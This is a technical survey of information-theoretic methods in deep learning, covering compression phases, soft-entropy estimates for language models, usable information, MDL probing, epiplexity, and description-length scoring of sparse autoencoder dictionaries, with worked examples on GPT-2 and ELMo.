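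Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. They trained small tanh networks, with layers of 12 to 2 units, to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits into two classes. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more passes.

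Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases, and believed that compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. They argued that once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise, and this noise removes information that is not needed to predict the labels. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the labels, which fits this account poorly.

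### What caused the compression

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the two phases, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The same happened in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, where they used a different estimator.

As the weights grow, more of a tanh unit's outputs land in the same few bins, as in the earlier single-neuron example, so the estimated information falls. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half its inputs, but its other outputs spread further apart, so the estimate keeps rising.

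Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation can occur separately. Some of their networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting. Compression did not depend on random updates either. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness.

One of their experiments tests more directly whether networks drop what they don't need. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which only 30 were relevant to the answer, and measured its information about the two groups separately, assuming a fixed amount of noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant inputs and the total information, I(X;T), both rose. The network was therefore suppressing irrelevant inputs while it learned to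 use the others, with no separate compression phase, and this could not be seen from the total alone.

Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the original tanh experiment with noise built into the network. Information about the input rose, then fell as inputs of the same class clustered together. When they added a penalty that limited the weight growth that causes clustering, this compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Without the penalty, the network began to do worse on test data while two of its layers were still compressing.

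Goldfeld and colleagues also saw clustering in a linear network and in a small example with a variant of ReLU, so saturating functions like tanh are not its only cause. Training can move the activations for inputs of the same class closer together in several kinds of network, but this need not help the network generalise. Without noise, the activations in a cluster also remain distinct, so a later layer could still separate them.

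### The soft-entropy estimator

In 2026, Conklin and colleagues revived the two-phase theory for large language models. Binning every entry of every activation in these models would take far too much memory, so they used the soft-entropy estimator from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

1. Rescale each activation z to length 1, which keeps only its direction.
2. Draw 100 random points w₁, …, w₁₀₀ on the sphere of vectors of length 1, and compute the cosine of the angle between z and each point.
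3. Turn the cosines into 100 shares that add up to one, with a softmax: pᵢ(z) = exp(cos(z,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z,wⱼ)/ε). The nearest points get the largest shares, and a smaller ε makes the assignment sharper.
4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample, and compute the entropy of the average.

To get the mutual information with a label, such as the current token, they repeat the last step separately for the activations with each label and subtract the weighted average of those entropies from the overall entropy. They divide the result by log 100, the largest possible entropy, and average over layers.

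Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common words. Every "cat" activation is assigned to the points in shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and every "dog" activation in shares of 0.1 and 0.9. The average shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit, while each word's own shares have an entropy of 0.469 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.531 bits. The exact value is 1 bit, because the activation identifies the word with certainty. The estimate is too low because the analyst's soft assignment acts as added noise.

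The thesis tested the estimator on Gaussian data with 16 to 256 dimensions, where the exact entropy is known. Its errors were generally small, and with only 100 samples it did better than ordinary binning or clustering. A layer of a large language model has thousands of dimensions and a much less regular distribution, and its exact entropy is unknown.

Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current token and Y all the text after it. But most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues instead label each activation by the last one, two, three or four tokens, and use the same number of following tokens for Y. They call I(X;T) "complexity" and I(T;Y) "expressivity", and measure how close the compression is to optimal by the ratio of expressivity to complexity, with 1 as the optimum.

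### Language models during training

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text from the C4 dataset, each up to 512 tokens, through saved versions of OLMo2, a family of open models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. Then, as the prediction loss began to level off, complexity fell and the ratio moved towards 1. Expressivity held steady during this second phase when the labels were one token long, but it also fell when they were three or four tokens long.

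The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the expansion but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data before it can compress much.

Size alone does not explain the pattern. Among the Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount of text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed late in training while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding. Pythia's training set was less than a tenth the size of the smallest OLMo2 model's, so the larger Pythia model may have needed more training. The thesis also found late compression in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but not in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words.

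The expansion and compression in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model also appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other collections of text. This makes it unlikely that they were an accident of the sample, but all these checks used the same estimator, so a different one might give a different result.

Other evidence for two phases in language models is weaker. *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2025) reports expansion followed by compression during fine-tuning, but its training objective first rewards information about the input and then gradually shifts the reward to information about the label. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports repeated cycles during pretraining instead of one long compression phase. The two papers measure entropy differently,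 so their findings may not conflict.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families. They computed each model's scores using one-token labels and correlated these scores with the models' average results on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. They also measured how much information the activations contain about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response.

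| Quantity | Rank correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

According to this estimator, the activations of better models tend to contain less information about the current token, but not noticeably more about the next one. The ratio's correlation with instruction following alone was only 0.07.

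Preference information was the best predictor, but Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred responses in their data are often more correct or relevant. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones would probably score well on both this measure and the benchmarks, whether or not it had compressed anything. The 47 models are also not independent, because models from the same family share much of their data and design.

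Even a perfect correlation would not identify which structure matters inside any one model. Each model gets a single number, averaged over its layers, so two models with the same number could keep different information. Researchers would have to change the compression in one model, while holding its data and size fixed, to find out whether compression improves performance. To find out which directions matter, they would have to intervene on the directions themselves.

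### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces models "optimally compressed for next-sequence prediction". Their optimum is the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), where every bit kept about the input gives a full bit about the output. They acknowledge in a footnote that this line is generally looser than the true bottleneck frontier. In the earlier two-bit example, where Y is a noisy copy of A, even the best encoder gets at most 0.64 bits about Y for each bit it keeps, so it would look far from optimal against this line.

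They could not compute the true frontier for large vocabularies. Language has a lot of noise in this sense because a passage can continue in many ways, so the frontier probably lies well below the line. The distance from the line then reflects both how inefficient the representation is and how unpredictable the text is.

Shortening the context can also make the line invalid as a limit. The line comes from the data-processing inequality, which requires T to depend on Y only through X. This holds if X is the whole preceding text, but not if X is only the last token, because the activation also depends on earlier tokens. In the XOR process, for example, the best summary after the second random bit keeps only whether the two bits are equal. This determines the next token but gives no information about the current token taken alone, so complexity would be 0 and expressivity 1 bit, which is above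 the supposed limit.

Longer labels reduce this problem but create another. If every label occurred only once, grouping activations by the preceding tokens or by the following tokens would put one activation in each group. Complexity and expressivity would then be equal, and their ratio would be 1 for any network, even an untrained one. Real three-token sequences do repeat, so this effect could explain only part of the finding that models look closer to optimal as the labels get longer. Conklin and colleagues also treat their four-token estimates as noisy.

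### What a falling score means

Conklin and colleagues argue that their estimates are useful for comparisons because the data stay fixed, though they do not claim to measure the true entropy of a model's activations. Their argument is reasonable, but a fall in the score does not show what has changed in the activations.

The scores are much lower than the exact values. The highest complexity for any of the open models, with one-token labels, was 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the activation completely identifies the current token, so the exact value is that token's full entropy, which is several bits in ordinary text.

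Complexity can also fall because a model adds information about context. In the "cat" and "dog" example, suppose context moves half the occurrences of each word close to the other reference point. Both words then have the same average shares, and the estimate drops from 0.531 to 0 bits. This would happen even if some smaller difference between the activations still identified the word. The thesis describes a similar process in BERT, where activations for the same token spread out and overlap with those for other tokens as the model represents more context.

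The benchmark results fit this reading. In better models, a smaller share of the measured information is about the current token and a larger share is about the combinations of two, three and four tokens. So I would not take the correlation of −0.38 as evidence that better models discard more. The fall in complexity with longer labels is harder to explain this way, though context beyond those few tokens could have the same effect.

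The estimator also ignores some information by design. It treats two activations that point in the same direction as identical, even if one is ten times as long. Its 100 reference points measure only 100 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a detail stored along one other direction will usually change the shares very little, even if a later layer depends on it.

### Details that nobody asked for

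A more direct way to see what a network keeps is to give it an input with many details, ask about one of them, and look for the others in its activations. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues did this in *What do your logits know?* (2026), using three models that accept both images and text and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. They showed each model a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the scene contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the position where the model produces its answer.

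The answer was only yes or no, but the probes recovered nearly everything the researchers looked for, including the sphere's size and material and the number and colours of the other objects. Only the sphere's position in the image was harder to recover. Photographs gave similar results.

The output scores for "yes" and "no" contained much less information, mainly about things that affect the answer, such as how blurred the image was. When the probes could also use the scores of other high-ranking tokens, they recovered the sphere's size and material reliably, and some facts about the background. The model therefore discarded information mostly at the very end, and even there incompletely.

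Most of these details may have had no effect on the answer. They could remain because a detail stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it, and the training objective does not directly reward cancelling it.

Another explanation, from Fedzechkina and colleagues, is that a general-purpose model has no single relevance variable. Training has prepared it for many questions, and the next might be about the sphere's material or the number of cubes. Information irrelevant to one answer may be relevant to the next, although attention would let the model retrieve it from the image when needed.

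## What changes if only information that a limited reader can extract counts?

The probes that recovered the blue sphere's size and material were linear, so those details were easy to read as well as present. Mutual information does not measure how easy information is to read. It stays the same under any one-to-one scrambling, and no later computation can increase it, even though much of a network's computation puts information into a form that its later layers can use.

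*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted, encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else learns almost nothing about the plans until the messages are decrypted.

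### Usable information

The remedy is to choose a set V of allowed readers in advance, such as all linear classifiers. A reader f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each value of Y. It can also answer without an input, which we write as f[∅](y). The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the set is

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

where inf means the lowest value that readers in V can approach. Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

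I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible reader, this equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is proportional to the variance in Y that the regression explains. Unlike mutual information, it is not symmetric, because Y can be easy to predict from X even when X is hard to predict from Y.

Suppose an activation holds two independent fair bits, A and B, and Y is their XOR. The mutual information between the activation and Y is 1 bit. A linear reader takes a weighted sum of A and B, adds an offset and converts the result to a probability. It can classify three of the four cases correctly, but it loses at least as much on the fourth as it gains by being confident about the other three. It does best by answering 50% every time, so the usable information is 0 bits.

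Now let a layer compute C = max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The XOR equals A + B − 2C, so a linear reader that sees all three values can predict it perfectly. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information more usable.

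Usable information is also easier to estimate. An estimator of mutual information has to allow for any relationship between X and Y, including ones that take exponentially many samples to detect. With a limited set of readers, we only need to know how well those readers can do. Xu and colleagues prove that the error from using N samples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

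B is a limit on the size of the readers' log-probabilities. R_N measures how well the readers can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks like 1/√N. For linear readers whose inputs, targets and weights all have length at most 1, the error with a million samples is below 0.04 nats with 98% confidence, in any number of dimensions. The usable information itself is at most 0.5 nats in that case.

This guarantee assumes we find the best reader in the set. That is realistic for linear readers, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses language models as readers, and training may not find the best one.

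### Sending labels with an online code

Usable information depends on the best reader in the set, however much data it takes to find that reader. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the cost of learning. They imagine that Alice has a network's activations and a label for each one, while Bob has only the activations. Alice sends Bob the labels with an online, or prequential, code:

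1. They agree on a probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely, which costs log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train the probe on these labels. Alice then uses its predictions to send the next 0.1%, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

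The description length is the total number of bits Alice sends. She never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe himself. The total still reflects how much data the probe needs to learn the property, because the early blocks take more bits while the probe predicts badly. If a probe can predict a yes-or-no property perfectly after 100 labels, Alice sends roughly 100 bits. If it needs 10,000 labels, she sends roughly 10,000 bits, even though the final accuracy and the usable information are the same.

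They tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using the parts of speech of 950,000 words. For comparison, they used a control task in which each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
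| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 gives a word the same activation in every sentence. A large probe can therefore memorise each word's random tag, but it can't always predict the real tag of a word like "run", which depends on the sentence. Layer 0 seems to encode the random tags better than the real ones if we measure accuracy, but the random tags take 75% more bits to send because the probe has to learn them word by word. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

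A second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar totals at layer 0 (163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones). It also removed unneeded units from the probe, leaving 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Researchers still use the method, though ELMo is long out of date. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The paper updates one probe continuously, mixing in older samples, instead of retraining the probe for each block. It also sets a stricter standard, that a good probe should compress the real labels but not the control labels. The ELMo probe would fail this test at layer 0 because it compressed the random tags by a factor of 17, from the about 5,100 kilobits needed to send them without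 any learning.

### What fine-tuning adds to a model

The same code can measure what a whole language model learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use it to ask whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, teaches a model something new or elicits an ability it already had. They define excess description length as

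EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L_test(θ*).

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the n training labels, where the bits for each label equal the loss ℓ of the model just before it trains on that example. The second is the number of bits needed to send n new labels with the final model, θ*. Suppose that the first 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1 bit each and the rest take 0.2 bits each, and that the final model's test loss is also 0.2 bits per label. Alice sends 280 bits, and 1,000 new labels would take 200 bits with the final model, so the EDL is 80 bits.

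With random labels, the two terms cancel because nothing the model learns helps it predict new labels. The EDL can be negative if the model memorises its training data and gets worse on new examples.

Donoway and colleagues expect that eliciting an ability a model already has takes few bits, with each extra example adding less than the last. Teaching a new ability should take many more bits, and the gain per example may rise at first, until the examples cover everything the task requires. They preview experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models that fit this account. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight when the model already had the ability, and above 1 bit when the ability was new. Teaching a model a required skill first, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed for the main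 task by a factor of 10 to 100.

The EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the data, so comparisons between models should use the same training procedure. Like average loss, it also hides rare abilities. It is a single total, so it does not show where the new information is in the model or what it is about.

### Does the online code pay for the weights?

At the end of the protocol, Bob has both the labels and the trained network. If he had started with the trained network, the labels would have cost only L̂, the final network's total loss on its own training data. It is tempting to treat the remaining bits, called the regret,

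R = L_online − L̂,

as the price of the weights. But every bit that Alice sends encodes a label, so it was unclear what description of the weights these bits could pay for.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a precise version. If training is deterministic, then under a condition discussed below, the average regret is at least

H(θ|X),

the entropy of the trained weights θ given the training inputs X. This is the average length of the best code for the weights if the receiver knows the inputs, the training procedure and how likely each set of labels is, but not the actual labels. If training involves random choices, the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the inputs, takes the place of this entropy.

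The proof requires the final network to give its training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them by inferring them from the weights. This condition fails if the network fits its training data badly, and it can fail if the weights almost uniquely identify the labels. Yang and colleagues cannot check it directly for realistic networks.

Even where the bound holds, it may be very loose. Kolchinsky and colleagues argued that in most classification problems, each input has only one possible label. In that case, if training is deterministic, the inputs determine the labels and hence the weights, so H(θ|X) is zero. The regret can still be large, so it doesn't measure the length of this code.

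In 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Some of this advantage follows from how the regret is defined. Alice encodes each block with a network that has not yet trained on it, so the length of the online code is a sum of losses on unseen data, and the regret subtracts the loss on training data from that sum. The result was similar in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, except for three that underfit badly and had negative regret. Yang and colleagues have not tried the measure on transformers or language.

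### Epiplexity

Usable information and the online code both start with labels that someone has chosen. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data without a particular task. They use a two-part code and allow only programs P that run within a time limit T. The best program is

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] },

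where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives the data. Its length, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to this observer.

For example, a cryptographic generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but an observer who cannot break the generator must treat nearly all of it as random. The output's epiplexity is close to zero, because the observer can do no better than a very short program that gives every string the same probability.

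Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates by a simple rule. They used three rules, and a short program can generate the data for each. The first rule produced regular patterns that the models learned quickly, so there was little structure to acquire. The second produced output that the models never learned to predict. The third produced partly predictable patterns, and only its data had high epiplexity.

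A reader with more computing time usually finds more structure, but sometimes finds less. Past a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps of the third rule suddenly did better than one that predicted the result directly, probably because it had learned the short rule itself. The epiplexity then fell abruptly.

No one can search all programs, so the estimates rely on neural networks. The simpler method trains a network and measures the area under its loss curve and above its final loss, much as EDL does. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergences between teacher and student. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

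High epiplexity can accompany a worse training loss. Models trained on chess games with the final board listed before the moves had a higher loss but acquired more structure than models trained on the same games with the moves first. After fine-tuning, the board-first models were better at judging which side was ahead and about as good at chess puzzles.

Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, regardless of whether a later task needs it. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built one dataset with an elaborate background and few useful clues, and another with a simpler background and many clues. A score meant to reflect total learned structure favoured the first dataset in all three runs, but in two of them a probe for the clues did better on the network trained on the second. The experiment is weak evidence against epiplexity,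 because the score was almost entirely the network's lowest validation loss, which Finzi and colleagues distinguish from their measure. Epiplexity still has the same problem, though, because it counts structure in the background too.

### Whose reading counts?

Anyone measuring usable information must choose a set of readers as well as the relevance variable Y. In the XOR example, the original activation has 0 bits of usable information for a linear reader and 1 bit for a reader with a hidden layer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, find the same dependence when comparing networks, where two representations that differ for a rigid reader may be equivalent for a more flexible one.

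A score of zero from a linear reader does not show that the network cannot use the information, because a network's next layer is usually nonlinear. In the XOR example, the layer that computes C uses A and B even though the linear reader scores zero.

We could instead use the network's own later layers as the reader. In a similar approach, Almudévar and Ortega freeze the part of a network that produces its answers, feed it another representation through a trainable adapter, and measure how much the loss increases. This is closer than an outside probe to how the network uses a representation, although a powerful adapter could perform computation that the network itself does not. If we allow no adapter and no reader except the network's own later layers, the score depends only on the network's prediction loss, which is the same as measuring importance by predictions.

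A high score from an outside probe does not show that the network itself uses the information the probe reads. The probe predicted 96% of the random tags from layer 0 of ELMo, but ELMo cannot have used those tags, since the researchers assigned them independently of its training. A short code also does not show that training put the information in the network. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, the code took 462 kilobits with layer 0 and 192 with the next layer. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones, the code with the next layer still took only 294 kilobits, so random weights produced more than half of the saving.

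*Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on epiplexity, likewise reports that how well an observer can predict a representation may not match how effectively a later learner can use it. To find out whether the network itself uses the information, we have to change the activation, for example by removing what the probe reads. In the toy layer with ten copied flips and ten separate ones, a linear reader can extract every flip perfectly. Each flip therefore carries 1 bit of usable information, so this measure is no better than mutual information at identifying the flip that the next layer depends on.

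## How is a sparse dictionary scored by description length?

Researchers score a sparse dictionary by how many bits it takes to send the activations using it. This needs no labels, unlike the online code of Voita and Titov, which sends labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The message contains the strengths of the active features and, in some versions, the dictionary that turns them back into activations. The best dictionary gives the shortest total message.

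### The simplest factorisation

Researchers must choose how many directions a dictionary will have before training it. With too few, it misses some features, and with too many, it may split one true feature into several. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", which might settle both what a feature is and how many directions the dictionary should have.

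If each row of a matrix A is one activation, dictionary learning approximates A by a product SD. Each row of D is a direction, and each row of S lists the strengths of those directions for one activation. One way to score the dictionary is to sort the entries of each matrix into 100 bins, treat the share of entries in a bin as its probability p, and count −log₂ p bits for every entry in that bin. The sum over both matrices is the "total information". A sparse S takes few bits under this measure. If 99% of its entries are zero, each zero takes 0.015 bits and every other entry takes at least 6.6. A larger dictionary adds entries to D but may make S sparser, so the total can rise or fall.

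Anthropic's team tried this on synthetic data made by randomly projecting a known number of true factors into 32 dimensions. They trained dictionaries of many sizes and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The curve "bounced" when the dictionary had as many directions as there were true factors, and those dictionaries had the best combinations of low error and low information. The team called the work preliminary but thought that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

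### Choosing a dictionary within a tolerance

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for choosing among SAEs:

1. Set a tolerance for either the reconstruction error or the model's loss.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsities, all within the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths to fewer and fewer bits, and stop before the error exceeds the tolerance.
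4. For each feature i, find the share of inputs pᵢ(a) on which its rounded strength equals a, including a = 0. Then add up the entropies, −Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a).
5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

They tested the procedure on the MNIST digits, using the images themselves instead of a network's activations. All the SAEs had a mean squared error of about 0.015, and about 5 bits for each nonzero strength were enough to keep the error at that level.

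Small dictionaries needed many active features per image, and each feature was a small fragment of a digit. Very large dictionaries needed only a few active features, but identifying them took many bits, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and their features were longer strokes that could be part of several different digits.

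Sparsity alone would have favoured the near-copies of whole digits, so description length was the more sensible criterion here. But the judgement that strokes are the right parts is based on how they look, and digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

### Why the entropies add up

Step 4 adds the features' entropies as if no feature revealed anything about another. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend this with a condition they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features z, then

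e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ).

For example, someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" can understand "big blue ball" without learning anything about that particular combination. If features did not combine this way, we would have to study their interactions, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs.

The usual SAE decoder meets the condition because each active feature adds its own vector to the reconstruction, whatever else is active. A nonlinear decoder might allow a shorter message, but Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude it because one feature's effect could then depend on all the others. Their method therefore searches for the shortest description that people can read one feature at a time, which may be longer than the shortest possible one.

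*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) extends this point to explanations in general. If an explanation can be any statement a person could understand, its complexity depends on that person's goals, prior beliefs and computing ability, so no single code gives description lengths that everyone has to accept.

### A dictionary for GPT-2

Without knowing how often each feature is active, we can still put an approximate upper limit on the description length:

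DL ≲ L₀ (B + log₂ D).

L₀ is the average number of active features, B is the number of bits used for each feature's strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. In an open-source SAE for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, about 65 of 25,000 features are active on each token. Naming one feature takes 14.6 bits and sending its strength takes 7, so describing each token's activation takes about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending its 768 numbers directly.

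Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance. For a given variance and squared error, Gaussian numbers are the hardest to compress, and they need ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits each, if the error may be 7% of the variance. An ideal code for the raw activation would therefore need at most 1,473 bits to match the SAE's accuracy. Most of the apparent fourfold saving comes from the looser error tolerance, although the ideal code would not divide the activation into interpretable features.

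At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but naming it would take 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and giving its strength would take another 7, for a total of 2,006. The paper gives 13,993 bits because it multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7, as one of its authors confirmed to a reader. The ordinary SAE still has the shorter description, but by a much smaller margin than the paper reports.

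A more realistic way to memorise is to store only the activations that occur in the dataset. With 100 million of them, naming the right one takes 27 bits, far fewer than any SAE needs. But each entry has 768 weights, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits per weight, and the receiver uses that entry for only one token. Once we count the bits needed to send the dictionary, memorising takes more bits than sending the activations directly. Measuring the error on new data also rules out this dictionary, because its stored activations will rarely match new ones closely enough.

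### How the choice of code changes the score

The 1,405-bit figure depends on several decisions unrelated to GPT-2. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Code for the GPT-2 dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| The formula above, with the decoder free | 1,405 |
| Leave out the order of the active features | 1,103 |
| Use 5 bits for each strength instead of 7 | 1,275 |
| Include the decoder, for 100 million tokens | 1,406 |
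| Include the decoder, for 100,000 tokens | 2,941 |

The formula includes the bits needed to specify the order of the 65 active features, but adding the same vectors in any order gives the same reconstruction. There are 65! possible orders, so leaving the order out saves log₂ 65!, or 302 bits. The entropies in step 4 already leave it out, and they save more bits if some features are much more common than others.

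The decoder has 25,000 × 768 weights, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so the number of bits it adds per token depends on how many tokens the message covers. It adds about 1.5 bits per token over 100 million tokens but 1,536 over 100,000. For fewer than about 39,000 tokens, sending the decoder and the features takes more bits than sending the activations directly.

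Ayonrinde and colleagues assume there is enough data to ignore the bits needed to send the decoder. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that sender and receiver agreed on the decoder in advance, so sending it takes no bits for any amount of data.

These choices can change which dictionary scores best. Suppose a dictionary of 100,000 features met the same tolerance with only 50 active. The formula then gives 1,180 bits per token, 224 fewer than before. But the larger decoder takes another 461 million bits, so the smaller dictionary has the shorter total description for fewer than about 2.1 million tokens. The best dictionary size therefore depends partly on how much data we imagine sending, unless we leave the decoder out of the total.

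The tolerance matters at least as much. With the ideal code for the raw activation, halving the allowed squared error adds half a bit per number, or 384 bits in total. If the tolerance is set on the model's loss instead, next-token prediction is again the measure of what to keep. A reported description length means little without the code and tolerance used to compute it.

Because the method only compares finished dictionaries, it also requires training many SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training objective, but have not tried it. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, instead add a stand-in for the size of the dictionary. They penalise each direction's largest strength anywhere in the data, in addition to the usual penalty on strengths, so a direction that helps with only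 a few samples tends to drop out altogether. On small image patches, this concentrated activity in fewer directions than the usual penalty did alone. The penalty is not measured in bits, and they did not test it on SAEs for language models.

### When is it worth splitting a feature?

As dictionaries grow, features often split into narrower ones. Some splits are informative, such as when a feature for mathematical terminology in a small dictionary may become separate features for quantifiers and category theory in a larger one. Other splits add little, as when Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

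Ayonrinde and colleagues use an example to show how sparsity encourages splitting. Two properties, A and B, each add a fixed vector to the activation when present. A dictionary can have one feature for A and one for B, with both active when both properties are present. Or it can have three features, for A alone, B alone, and the two together, so that at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

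Suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of inputs.

| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs | Three features | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs | Three features | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Choosing the sparser dictionary always gives three features, whereas choosing the shorter description gives two when A and B are independent and so occur together on 1% of inputs. It adds the third once they occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. Including the decoder in the description raises this threshold a little. In GPT-2, a third direction would take 6,144 bits, which the savings would offset after about 24,000 inputs if A and B occurred together on 8% of them.

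The three-feature dictionary has the shorter description length at 8% only because the code treats each feature separately, reflecting the requirement that we can read the features independently. We can work out exactly which of A and B are present from either set of features, so both sets carry the same information. A code that used the relationships between features would take 0.680 bits for both dictionaries, and description length would give no reason to choose between them.

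In a dictionary of fixed size, a combined feature such as "A and B" also takes a place that could go to a direction the dictionary does not yet contain. Adding "A and B" would only shorten the message, without reducing the error as a new direction would. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that splitting therefore has to meet a stricter standard than the one in the table.

### Codes for hierarchies

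Every bird is an animal, so a "bird" feature can be active only when the "animal" feature is. A code can exploit this by first sending whether "animal" is active, then sending whether "bird" is active only for inputs where "animal" is. Suppose that 10% of inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird. The "animal" feature takes an average of 0.469 bits per input, and the "bird" feature takes 1 bit on a tenth of the inputs, for an average total of 0.569 bits per input. Coding the two features separately takes 0.755 bits per input.

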